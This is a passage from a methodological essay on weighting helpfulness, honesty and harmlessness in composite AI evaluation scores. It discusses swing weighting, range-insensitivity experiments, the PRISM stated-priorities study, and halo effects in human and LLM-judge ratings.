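| Equalize variance shares | 0.30, 0.30, 0.41 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.4 |
| Equalize correlations with the composite | 0.26, 0.26, 0.49 | 25.6%, 25.6%, 48.7% | 1.9 |

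*Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2020) repeats the standard advice to avoid indicators that correlate strongly with others, because they add redundancy. Dropping such an indicator also avoids the work of measuring something twice. In the example, however, helpfulness predicts only 81% of the variance in honesty (the square of their 0.9 correlation). A composite without honesty would ignore the other 19%, so it would not show when a helpful model is unusually dishonest.

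Nvidia's researchers later trained a reward model on the helpfulness ratings alone, and it scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for a model trained on all five attributes (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). They add that a single rating avoids possible conflicts between the five training objectives and the need to choose weights. On the hardest chat comparisons, where both responses are good, the helpfulness-only model did slightly worse, scoring 84.2 against 85.5. These are small differences between two training runs, but they suggest that the other four attributes were largely unnecessary for this purpose. That fits with helpfulness being a rating of overall quality, and it doesn't justify dropping honesty or harmlessness from a score where helpfulness means something narrower.

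Merging two criteria by averaging their scores gives the same composite as splitting one weight equally between them. When the criteria are noisy measurements of one quality, either method is better than dropping one of them, because the errors partly cancel. For example, if two tests have a correlation of 0.9 only because they measure the same quality with independent errors of equal size, that quality accounts for 90% of the variance in each test and 95% of the variance in their average. The average of two imperfectly correlated z-scores has a standard deviation below 1 (0.97 in this example), so restandardizing it before weighting gives it slightly more influence.

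If honesty matters for its own sake, though, splitting is a mistake. It halves the value of honesty relative to harmlessness merely because honest models also tend to be helpful. The scores of two equally helpful models that differ only in honesty would be closer together than the evaluator intended.

Splitting can also fail to have its intended effect. *AURA* (2025) describes an AI system that conducts surveys and scores each answer on length, specificity, self-disclosure and emotion. It rejects equal weights because the correlations among length, disclosure and emotion range from 0.52 to 0.86, while specificity is fairly independent. Instead, it uses weights of 0.20 for length, 0.20 for disclosure, 0.35 for emotion and 0.25 for specificity. The three correlated features still have a combined weight of 0.75, the same as with equal weights. If all four features had the same spread, specificity's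 share of the score's variance would be 18.6% with equal weights and 18.7% with the new ones. The new weights had other purposes too, including more emphasis on features that vary widely, but limiting the redundancy would have required a lower combined weight for the three correlated features.

Some index builders notice the overlap but don't change the weights. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, includes a statistical review that reports a correlation of 0.93 between the indicator for fairness and non-discrimination and the broader dimension that contains it. The review describes the indicator as "somewhat redundant" and notes that the team could have moved some of its weight to environmental impact, which has a correlation of 0.70 with the same dimension. The team kept equal weights because they are simple and easy to explain. A high correlation between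 an indicator and its dimension is weaker evidence of redundancy than one between two separate indicators, because any indicator tends to correlate with an average that includes it.

Beauducel and Kock propose a formula that adjusts the weights for all the correlations at once. It multiplies the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of criteria. Each criterion's correlation with the composite is then proportional to its intended weight. With equal intended weights, these correlations are equal, as in the last row of the table. Beauducel and Kock measure a criterion's contribution by its squared correlation with the composite, so a criterion meant to contribute four times as much as another needs twice the intended weight. This measure differs from the variance share. In the example, the squared correlations are all 0.49,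 while harmlessness has a variance share of almost half.

They argue that if weights rest on theoretical or practical grounds, it is hard to justify letting the data distort them. But their adjustment makes the exchange rates depend on the data, and the results can be perverse. Suppose helpfulness correlates at 0.8 with both honesty and harmlessness, which correlate at 0.4 with each other. To give all three the same correlation with the composite, the formula assigns honesty and harmlessness equal positive weights and helpfulness a negative weight of the same size. Helpfulness would still rise with the composite across the models, because the more helpful ones are also more honest and harmless. But making a model more helpful without changing anything else would lower its score.

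## Experiments on how people set weights

Someone has to judge how many points of helpfulness one point of harmlessness is worth, because standard deviations and correlations can't determine it. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how well people make such judgments. They have mostly found that people adjust a criterion's weight too little when its range changes, an error called *range insensitivity*. The error shrinks when people are asked a more specific question, but it rarely disappears.

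### Swing weighting step by step

*Swing weighting* makes the range part of the question. The evaluator

1. states a worst and a best level for each criterion;
2. imagines a model at the worst level on every criterion;
3. chooses which criterion to move to its best level first, and gives that move, or swing, a score of 100;
4. scores each other swing against it, so that a swing worth half as much gets 50;
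5. divides each score by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

For the four invented models of the earlier sections, helpfulness runs from 50 to 80 and harmlessness from 96 to 99, so the imaginary worst model scores 50 and 96. Suppose the evaluator would first raise its helpfulness to 80, and thinks that raising its harmlessness to 99 would be worth 80% as much. These two improvements get scores of 100 and 80, which give weights of 0.56 for helpfulness and 0.44 for harmlessness. Three points of harmlessness are then worth 24 points of helpfulness, so one point of harmlessness is worth eight points of helpfulness.

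Adding the very unsafe model E widens the harmlessness range, which now runs from 60 to 99. Each point of harmlessness is still worth eight points of helpfulness, so the 39-point harmlessness swing is worth 312 points of helpfulness, more than ten times the helpfulness swing of 30. The evaluator should now move harmlessness first and give its swing a score of 100 and the helpfulness swing 9.6. The weights become 0.09 for helpfulness and 0.91 for harmlessness. The ratio of the harmlessness weight to the helpfulness weight rises from 0.8 to 10.4, by the same factor of 13 as the harmlessness range.

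The question "How important is safety?" doesn't mention levels, so someone who answers "slightly less important than helpfulness" might set the weight at 0.44 both before and after E joins. With the wider range, that weight makes one point of harmlessness worth only 0.6 points of helpfulness instead of eight.

### Whether weights follow ranges

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people adjust importance weights when a criterion's range changes. They had 24 psychology students evaluate five apartments and five sites for a natural gas plant. The students scored the options on six criteria and gave each criterion an importance weight. They then repeated the task after the researchers widened or narrowed the range of one criterion, such as the number of break-ins per year. The students were instructed to take ranges into account. Four could not follow the procedure. The other 20 produced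 40 revised weights, only one of which was correct. Nineteen moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction, and 5 stayed the same.

Most of the required changes were small, so random variation could have hidden a slight tendency to adjust. The errors also had little effect, changing the best option in only 3 of the 40 cases. A second experiment therefore used a larger change and a much simpler problem. In it, 69 students considered three cars that differed only in gas mileage and weight, and were told that the experimenter considered mileage twice as important. Then every car's mileage doubled, which widened the range from 10–30 miles per gallon to 20–60. The ratio of the importance weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1.

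In a group of 34 students, 24 said that the weights should not change, and 5 gave the right answer. The researchers told the other 35 that the weights had to change, which seems only to have confused them. Thirteen gave weights that did not add up to 1, and among the rest, twice as many chose the wrong direction as the right one. Some of the students who chose the wrong direction may have had a good reason, because the expected answer assumes that every extra mile per gallon is worth the same. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons over 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so a driver who cares about fuel costs should give the second range less weight.

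Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared two methods. One asked people directly for the ratios between weights, and the other used regression to infer the weights statistically. People adjusted too little under both, but the error was smaller with regression. To measure the adjustment, von Nitzsch and Weber developed a range sensitivity index. With two criteria, it is

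index = (new weight ratio − old weight ratio) / (correct new weight ratio − old weight ratio)

The index is 0 for someone who leaves the weights unchanged and 1 for someone who adjusts them fully. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists the results of earlier studies. Von Nitzsch and Weber found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A later study by Gedenk and Sattler (2005) found values from 0.07 to 0.73, with the same mean.

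The clearest comparison of methods is G. W. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, which reports two experiments. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes the design. People weighed a job's starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation, which ran from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in another. Doubling the vacation range should have doubled its weight relative to salary. Fischer used three kinds of question:

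- Direct importance: people assigned a weight to each range.
- Swing weighting: people judged the smaller swing as a fraction of the larger, for example that the vacation range was worth a fifth of the salary range.
- Trade-off: people changed one end of the more important range, for example by lowering the top salary, until the two ranges mattered equally.

According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that people take more account of ranges when the task makes them compare values across criteria. Trade-off questions also gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did, so sensitivity to ranges doesn't guarantee that a weight is right.

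The next table applies these values to the evaluator who started with weights of 0.56 and 0.44 and must adjust them after E joins. The thirteenfold change is much larger than Fischer's doubling, so the table illustrates what the index means and doesn't predict how people would behave.

| Size of the adjustment | Index | Weight on harmlessness | Helpfulness points per harmlessness point | Top model |
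|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, direct importance | 0.12 | 0.66 | 1.5 | D |
| Von Nitzsch and Weber, mean | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.1 | D |
| Fischer, swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.87 | 5.2 | C |
| Fischer, best trade-off result | 0.78 | 0.89 | 6.4 | C |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.91 | 8 | B |

The last three weights differ by only 0.04, but across them the exchange rate rises from 5.2 to 8 and the top-ranked model changes. When one weight is close to 1, a small change in it causes a large proportional change in the other.

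Weber and Borcherding (1993) reviewed the research in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*. According to Monat's summary of their review, people took too little account of ranges in every study, and analysts should avoid methods that rely on judgments of importance. Keeney had singled out paying too little attention to ranges as a mistake in a 1992 book, before setting out 12 mistakes in making trade-offs in a 2002 paper. Baron quotes Keeney as calling this neglect of ranges "the most common critical mistake".

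Not every study on Monat's list shows people making a mistake. In 1991, Beattie and Baron found that the range had no effect in five of six experiments, which Monat counts as range insensitivity. But their participants rated whole options, and the researchers used those ratings to calculate an exchange rate between the original units. That rate should stay the same when the range changes, because only a weight on a rescaled criterion has to change. Looking back, Baron treats the result as good news that did not hold up, because Mellers and Cooke later found that ranges did affect such ratings, even for an attribute as concrete as an apartment's distance from campus. People can therefore adjust too little for the range when they state weights and still let it influence them too much when they rate options.

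### Attempts at correction

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the word "importance" was part of the problem, because people use it for something stable. Someone who says that money always comes first doesn't expect to revise this whenever prices move closer together. The researchers suggested either dropping the word and asking only about changes from the worst level to the best, or keeping it and defining each range to cover all plausible options, not just the ones on offer.

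Baron describes an extension of the first idea. In most trade-off questions, the researcher fixes the range on one criterion and people adjust the other to match. Baron and Greene let people choose both, asking them to name an amount of extra tax and a percentage cut in the purchase of land for national parks that would be equally significant. This reduced the insensitivity further. An AI evaluator could likewise name a gain in helpfulness and a gain in harmlessness that seem equally valuable, without first looking at the models' scores.

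Another correction is to show people their inconsistencies. If an evaluator's weights imply a rate of 8 with one range and 3 with another, an analyst can point this out and ask which rate is closer to what the evaluator thinks. In studies of health, Baron and colleagues found that people did not seriously object to revising such answers, and that different methods of measurement agreed better afterwards. Revision makes the answers consistent, but people could still settle on a rate they would reject after more thought.

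Monat defends the second idea, wide ranges combined with ordinary importance weights, and gives an example where swing weighting might not be enough. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best on everything else. If the worst price gets 0 and the best 10, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive 3.0 (which Monat misprints as 0.3). Adjusting the weights with an index of 0.62, as in Fischer's swing weighting, leaves the cheapest car ahead by 5.07 to 4.94. With full adjustment, the most expensive car scores far higher than the cheapest.

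Monat then had 42 graduate students and staff evaluate three similar cars using both wide ranges and swing weighting. For the wide ranges, they named prices and fuel economies that they would consider excellent and very poor, and gave importance weights without considering the three cars. For swing weighting, each range ran only from the worst to the best value among the three cars. Nearly everyone's weights put the best-equipped car first under both methods. The methods differed more on the other two cars. One cost $100 less than the other but was slightly worse on fuel economy and style. Wide ranges never put the cheaper car ahead, while swing weighting did so for 6 of the 42 people. In a similar experiment with televisions, swing weighting gave what Monat considered the wrong order of the second and third sets for 23% of people. With electric guitars, the methods did about equally well.

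The errors came from participants who gave price too much weight for its small range. The median swing weight for a $200 difference in price was 0.33 among participants for whom the two methods gave different results for the cars, and 0.11 among the rest. Two-thirds of the participants preferred giving importance weights, and many found swing weighting confusing.

These results are weaker evidence against swing weighting than they look. Monat chose cases where the options differed little on a criterion people care about, which is where swing weighting on a narrow range is most likely to fail. The "correct" answer was also Monat's own judgment, and someone who wants to save $100 isn't obviously wrong to accept slightly worse fuel economy and style. Finally, the experiments changed both the range and the question, so they can't show whether swing weighting would have done as well on the wide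 ranges. In theory it should, because people would be comparing the moves the weights represent. Monat argues that this would correct for the range twice, but a swing weight corrects for it only once, whatever range the evaluator chooses.

Even on wide ranges, importance weights work only if people have roughly those ranges in mind when they say how important something is. Monat believes they do, subconsciously, but says the idea needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber had found that weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better than the others, although Monat replies that the two hadn't asked people to state those ranges.

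For AI models, the safest approach seems to be swing weighting on a fixed range, such as harmlessness from 90 to 100. The weights then don't need to change when the evaluator adds a new model, so failing to adjust them does no harm.

### Weaknesses of swing weighting

Even with a fixed range, the weights people give can depend on how the evaluator divides up the criteria. Suppose harmlessness, whose whole swing was worth 80, is split into refusing dangerous requests and avoiding offensive language. The two parts should add up to 80, but people tend to give the parts more weight in total than they gave the whole. Decision analysts call this splitting bias. If each part gets 60, harmlessness rises from 44% to 55% of the total weight, although nobody has decided that safety matters more. An evaluator can check for this by asking people to weight both the whole and the parts.

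The score of 100 for the first swing may also act as an anchor, so that people place the other scores too close to it. Baron found a larger effect in an experiment where 53 people imagined shopping for a CD player or a television. Some questions asked how much more they would pay to shorten the journey. Their answers implied that saving an hour was worth about $16 when the purchase was a $90 CD player and about $29 when it was a $270 television. People seemed to judge the money as a proportion of the price, even though the time saved was the same.

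Changing which side of the trade people had to fill in had an even larger effect. When asked how long they would travel to save $20 on the CD player, people gave answers that implied an hour was worth about $40. Measuring the exchange rate with only one form of the question would not reveal this effect.

Judging by proportions could easily affect harmlessness weights, because raising a model's share of harmless responses from 96% to 99% removes three-quarters of its harmful ones, while raising it from 60% to 63% removes less than a tenth. Baron holds that the difference usually matters more for decisions than the ratio. The ratio can matter, however, when an attacker keeps trying until something works. Such an attacker will need about 100 attempts instead of 25 in the first case, but only 2.7 instead of 2.5 in the second. An evaluator should therefore know whether the harm comes from ordinary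 users or from persistent attackers before scoring the swing.

The imaginary worst model causes a different problem, because a weighted sum assumes that a gain in helpfulness is worth the same however harmless the model is. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives a case from health economics where this kind of assumption fails. Extra years of life and good health can't be added, because good health adds nothing if life is extended by zero years, so health economists multiply the two instead. Helpfulness could work similarly. If a company would never release a model with 60% harmlessness, extra helpfulness in that model has no value to the company and could even make the model more dangerous. A question that starts from that model would give helpfulness too little weight for choosing among the models the company might release. Starting the question from a model with 90%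 harmlessness would avoid most of the problem.

The scores also have no outside check. Morton notes that other people can observe which of two things someone chooses but not how strongly that person prefers it. If an evaluator gives harmlessness a swing score of 80, a choice between real models can show that 80 is too high or too low only if the models are close enough that the exact score determines which one is chosen.

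### Objections to trading harm at all

Some people would refuse to score the swings because they see protection from serious harm as a right that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh. People have long argued over the same point in environmental policy. In *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, Shrader-Frechette answers critics such as Mark Sagoff and William Rees, and concludes that none of the formal, economic or ethical objections undermines the method's value to environmentalists.

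One reply to the objection is that people still make the trade when they refuse to state a rate. Anyone who chooses model D over model B accepts 3 more harmful responses per 100 harmful requests in return for 20 points of helpfulness. Stating the rate lets people debate it. Anyone who lets harmlessness decide everything has to prefer model A to model C, giving up 25 points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness. Few people would accept that if the harmful responses were mildly offensive jokes, though many would if they were help with biological weapons.

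A low weight can also be mistaken for a low regard for safety. Monat gives the example of bridges that all far exceed a safety standard. Safety still matters there, but the small differences in safety between the bridges don't, as with the family cars mentioned earlier. Asking about a move from 96% to 99% measures the value of that move, not of safety as a whole, and the same rate need not hold between 60% and 63%.

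These replies do not refute the belief that some harms should never be traded off. Someone with this belief can disqualify any model that helps with the worst requests and use weights only for the remaining differences. I think this is usually better than giving harmlessness a very large weight, which would also make trivial harms outweigh almost everything else.

### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

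No published experiment seems to have asked people to set swing weights for helpfulness against harm in AI models. The nearest evidence compares what people say matters to them with how they rate actual responses. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Before talking to any model, each person used a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to show how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Participants then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

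*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 of these responses, from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. The average importance was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 80.5 for safety. Converting these averages into weights would give helpfulness 35%, factuality 34% and safety 31%. But the sliders measured how strongly people agreed that each quality was important, and the statements didn't specify a worst or best level for each quality. Someone could agree completely with all three statements and still care much more about one quality when the models differ.

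Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. They used relative priorities, which show how a person ranked a quality against the other six on the list, and measured each quality in three ways:

- A text proxy is one feature of the response chosen to match the quality. For safety, it was the number of cautionary phrases, and for helpfulness, how similar the response was to the prompt in meaning.
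- A lens composite is a weighted sum of 12 text features, with weights fitted to predict how people perceived the quality.
- A model profile is the average of other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response.

For each measure, a coefficient shows how many more rating points people gave for a quality when they had given it higher priority.

| Measure of the quality | Average coefficient | Standard error |
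|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Lens composite | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Model profile | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Most of the text proxies were poor measures, so the zero result for them is weak evidence that people don't know what they want. Cautionary phrases were almost unrelated to how safe people thought a response was, and similarity to the prompt was almost unrelated to how helpful they found it. When the models were measured by other people's perceptions instead, people who gave a quality high priority did tend to favor models that were strong on it.

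Because the seven profiles were closely correlated, this result might have reflected a preference for generally good models. Chen and colleagues removed the part that the profiles shared, and the average coefficient fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. When they matched each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average was −0.06. People's priorities are therefore related to the particular qualities they reward. However, the profiles average over many raters and cover only the responses that people had chosen as best, which could account for part of the profiles' advantage over the other measures.

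Some of the strongest influences on ratings were features not mentioned in the survey. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, and the same increase in refusals or disclaimers with a rating 2.1 points lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference. A refusal makes a response safer only if the request was dangerous, and the study did not measure how harmful the responses were, so these results don't show that people care less about safety than they claim.

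People who asked for shorter answers in their feedback on some conversations gave length less weight in others, but their relative priorities for the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. Neither the comments nor the priorities helped much in predicting which responses a person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding their comments on their other conversations raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

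The coefficients can't serve as weights in a composite score because they describe differences between participants. If every participant doubled the reward for safety and the differences between them stayed the same, the coefficients wouldn't change. The ratings also measure how much a participant liked a response, whereas many of the harms that harmlessness tests cover fall on other people. To test whether range insensitivity affects AI evaluation, researchers could give one group a harmlessness range of 96% to 99% and another a range of 60% to 99%, then compare the exchange rates implied by each group's weights.

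## Halo effects in ratings by people and by language models

Even when an evaluator chooses an exchange rate carefully, it applies to ratings, and a rating of honesty can reflect more than honesty. The *halo effect* occurs when a rater's overall impression, or one salient trait, pulls the ratings of other traits toward it. Halo and a real link between qualities both make ratings rise and fall together, but only halo changes the exchange rate between the qualities from the one the evaluator set.

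The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.51 with those for physique. Intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but the correlation with physique is hard to explain unless the judge tended to rate each cadet high or low on everything.

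### How halo changes the exchange rate

Suppose raters find helpful answers more believable, so that the honesty rating rises by half a point for every extra point of helpfulness. If both ratings have a weight of 0.5, the composite is

0.5 × helpfulness + 0.5 × (honesty + 0.5 × helpfulness) = 0.75 × helpfulness + 0.5 × honesty

One point of helpfulness now makes up for 1.5 points of honesty, although the published weights imply a rate of one for one.

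The impression can also come from a quality that isn't in the formula, such as fluency. If each point of fluency adds a point to both ratings, it adds a full point to the composite, twice as much as a point of actual helpfulness or honesty. When the three qualities vary equally and independently, fluency accounts for two thirds of the composite's variance, even though its nominal weight is zero. Adjusting the two published weights doesn't help, because fluency adds the same amount to both ratings.

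Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that people show a halo effect when they rate text from language models. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process, and language models write very fluently. Nine of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used subjective rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete. This is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how much fluency raised those ratings.

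### Why a high correlation is not enough

In the fluency example, the ratings of helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.5 because half the variance of each comes from fluency. An accurate rater would produce the same correlation if the two qualities really did correlate at 0.5. The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 is ambiguous in the same way. The definitions of the two qualities overlap, but the annotators may also have let one impression determine both ratings.

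An outside measure can sometimes show whether a correlation between two ratings is a halo effect. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interviews, describes an experiment in which people rated photographs of university students. Students who looked attractive got higher ratings for expected academic performance, but attractiveness was unrelated to their actual performance. Honesty ratings could be checked in a similar way, using questions with known answers, but helpfulness has no comparable outside measure.

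The same study distinguishes valid from invalid halo and warns that removing halo can do more harm than good. If a rater's overall impression is accurate, it carries real information about each trait, and a correction would discard it. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a critical review, found every major element of the usual account wrong or problematic, including the assumptions that halo is common and harmful. Because researchers could not separate true from illusory halo, the review proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

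Researchers have since tried several ways to separate halo effects from real correlations between traits, each relying on an assumption that can fail. They can subtract overall quality from the ratings and check whether the remainders still correlate, change one trait while keeping the others fixed, or have different raters score different criteria.

### Subtracting overall quality

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used the first method to audit essay grading, and fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve LLM judges graded 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for a Brazilian school examination, three times each. In each reply, the judge scored five competencies from 0 to 200.

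Before any adjustment, the average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges, and was 0.64 in the human scores. The competencies correlate mostly because good writers tend to be good at all of them. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction, and *residual halo* is the average correlation between the residuals of different competencies. It rises if, for example, a judge scores one essay 40 points above the prediction on all five competencies and another 40 points below on all five.

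Residual halo averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest values, about 0.15. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, 0.49, nearly double the earlier Nova Lite's 0.25. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had 0.16, down from 0.38 in Llama 3.3 70B. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a new version of a judge has the same amount of halo as the previous one.

Residual halo can reflect accurate judgment as well as error. A judge that scores an essay above the prediction on every competency may have detected real strengths that the other graders missed.

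Sunkavalli first tested whether the models showed more halo than people by comparing these figures with those of trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The human average was 0.148. The preregistered test required the models to exceed it by more than 0.10, and they exceeded it by 0.116. But the models and the people had graded different essays, in different languages and on different traits. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analyzed all the scores together.

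| Raters and essays | Scores in the analysis | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| 12 LLM judges, Portuguese essays | LLM judges and human reference | 0.15 to 0.49 |
| Human raters, English set 7 | Human raters only | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Human raters, English set 8 | Human raters only | 0.26 |
| 11 LLM judges, English set 7 | LLM judges and human raters | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Human raters, English set 7 | LLM judges and human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 |
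| 11 LLM judges, English set 8 | LLM judges and human raters | 0.27 to 0.58 |
| Human raters, English set 8 | LLM judges and human raters | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, and no LLM judge showed more halo on either set than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The human estimates rose from a range of 0.00–0.26 to a range of 0.36–0.59, even though the human raters had not rescored any essays.

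The number of raters could explain much of this change. The statistical model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores, including those of the rater under study. With only two raters, half of each rater's overall impression ends up in the quality estimate, and subtracting that estimate removes it. In a simple example, raters score five traits, and each score is the sum of the essay's quality, the rater's overall impression of it and a separate error for that trait. Impressions and errors have equal variance. Estimating quality by averaging all the scores gives a residual correlation of 0.29 with two raters and 0.48 with 13, although the raters have the same halo in both cases.

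The first comparison therefore probably understated halo in people. The second may overstate it, because 11 of the 13 raters were LLM judges, so the estimate of quality mostly reflects what those judges have in common. Where the two people saw an essay differently from the judges, the difference counts toward the people's halo.

Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, and admits that a different first result might not have prompted the second check. There is no good support in these data for claiming that language models show more halo than people, or less. Comparing studies that use different raters or different traits would provide even weaker evidence. All of this evidence comes from student essays, so the figures may not carry over to ratings of helpfulness and honesty, which are defined differently and are actually related to each other in different ways than essay traits are.

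The audit also found that judges can compress the scale, which affects weights even without a halo effect. On the Portuguese essays, the LLM judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern. A check that avoided this problem found compression on two of four sets of English essays, none on another, and the reverse on the last. When a judge compresses one criterion more than the others, that criterion loses influence over the composite, as if someone had lowered its weight.

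A judge's severity matters less for rankings, because marking every model down by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, provided the same judge scores them all. If a leaderboard upgrades its judge partway through, the models scored by the new judge may gain or lose simply because the judge changed. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores by an average of 133 points out of 1,000.

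### Overall verdicts and criterion scores

Feuer and colleagues provide evidence closer to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They studied how LLM judges reach an overall preference on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They changed the judge's instructions so that it gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria, without telling it how to weight the criteria. The next table gives the correlation between each criterion and the overall score across models, averaged over four judges, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

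| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges implicitly reweight the criteria in favor of style and completeness. That may be true, but these correlations can't establish it, because a quality can correlate with the verdict across models without having any weight in it. If a judge's verdict depended only on correctness, and correctness and style had a correlation of 0.95 across models, style would also have a correlation of 0.95 with the verdict but a weight of zero. The models in the study ranged from the tiny OPT-125M to versions of GPT, and over such a wide range nearly all qualities tend to improve together.

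The correlation for safety, by contrast, could be low even if the judges cared a great deal about safety, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores and the correlation depends on small differences. In the four-model example from the earlier sections, harmlessness has half of the nominal weight but a correlation of −0.76 with the composite.

The near-perfect correlation for style could come from a halo effect. The judge had to give its overall preference and its criterion preferences together, and "style" is vague enough that the judge might have repeated its overall preference there. In that case, the overall preference would determine the style score rather than the reverse.

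Averages over hundreds of questions also hide individual verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work that tried to predict each of a judge's overall verdicts from the scores it gave on individual criteria. Those scores explained 74% of the variance in the verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The paper attributes the remainder to bias from outside the rubric, the list of criteria that the judge receives, but some of it must be random variation. A high percentage also doesn't guarantee a good judge, because a judge that gave every criterion and the verdict the same score, based on a single impression, would reach 100%.

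### Changing one trait at a time

Feuer and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring a weight. They took the answers of the top-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, altered all of them in one respect at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. To add factual errors, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. A language model made the other changes and was told to leave the factual claims alone.

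| Change to every answer | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that started with a score of 50 would drop to 43.5 if every answer contained a factual error, and to 2 if its tone were sarcastic. Because only one thing changed at a time, a general tendency for good models to be good at everything can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that the judge could penalize tone far more than factual errors, which is worrying for anyone who uses its verdicts to measure honesty.

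The percentages still aren't exchange rates between sarcasm and errors, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected one fact. To find the exchange rate, the researchers would have to vary the number of errors until they lowered the score as much as a stated amount of sarcasm did. The 13% also depends on both how heavily the judge penalized errors and how often it noticed them. A judge that catches every error could produce the same 13% loss as one that penalizes errors twice as heavily but misses half of them. Better instructions might fix the first judge's light penalty but wouldn't give the second judge the knowledge it lacks.

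People may share some of these preferences. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation was only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which score answers against known solutions.

To test for halo, a researcher changes one trait and checks whether the ratings of the others change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of text changes, each aimed at one aspect of quality, and found that LLM judges confused different criteria. They first sorted 11 common aspects into a clear hierarchy, and had people check what each change affected. This preparation is essential because some ratings should change together. An answer containing a false claim is less helpful, so a lower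 helpfulness rating isn't evidence of halo. But if an irritating tone lowers the rating for factual correctness, halo is the obvious explanation.

The judges in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Sunkavalli tested much newer judges but did not alter the essays, so we can't tell from that audit whether current judges still lower scores much more for sarcasm than for falsehood.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

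The third way to detect halo is to collect ratings for each criterion separately. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, recruited workers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site to rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers rated either one criterion per task or all five together. Rating all five together reduced the variance of ratings across the criteria for one text from 0.54 to 0.34 for the reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for the profiles.

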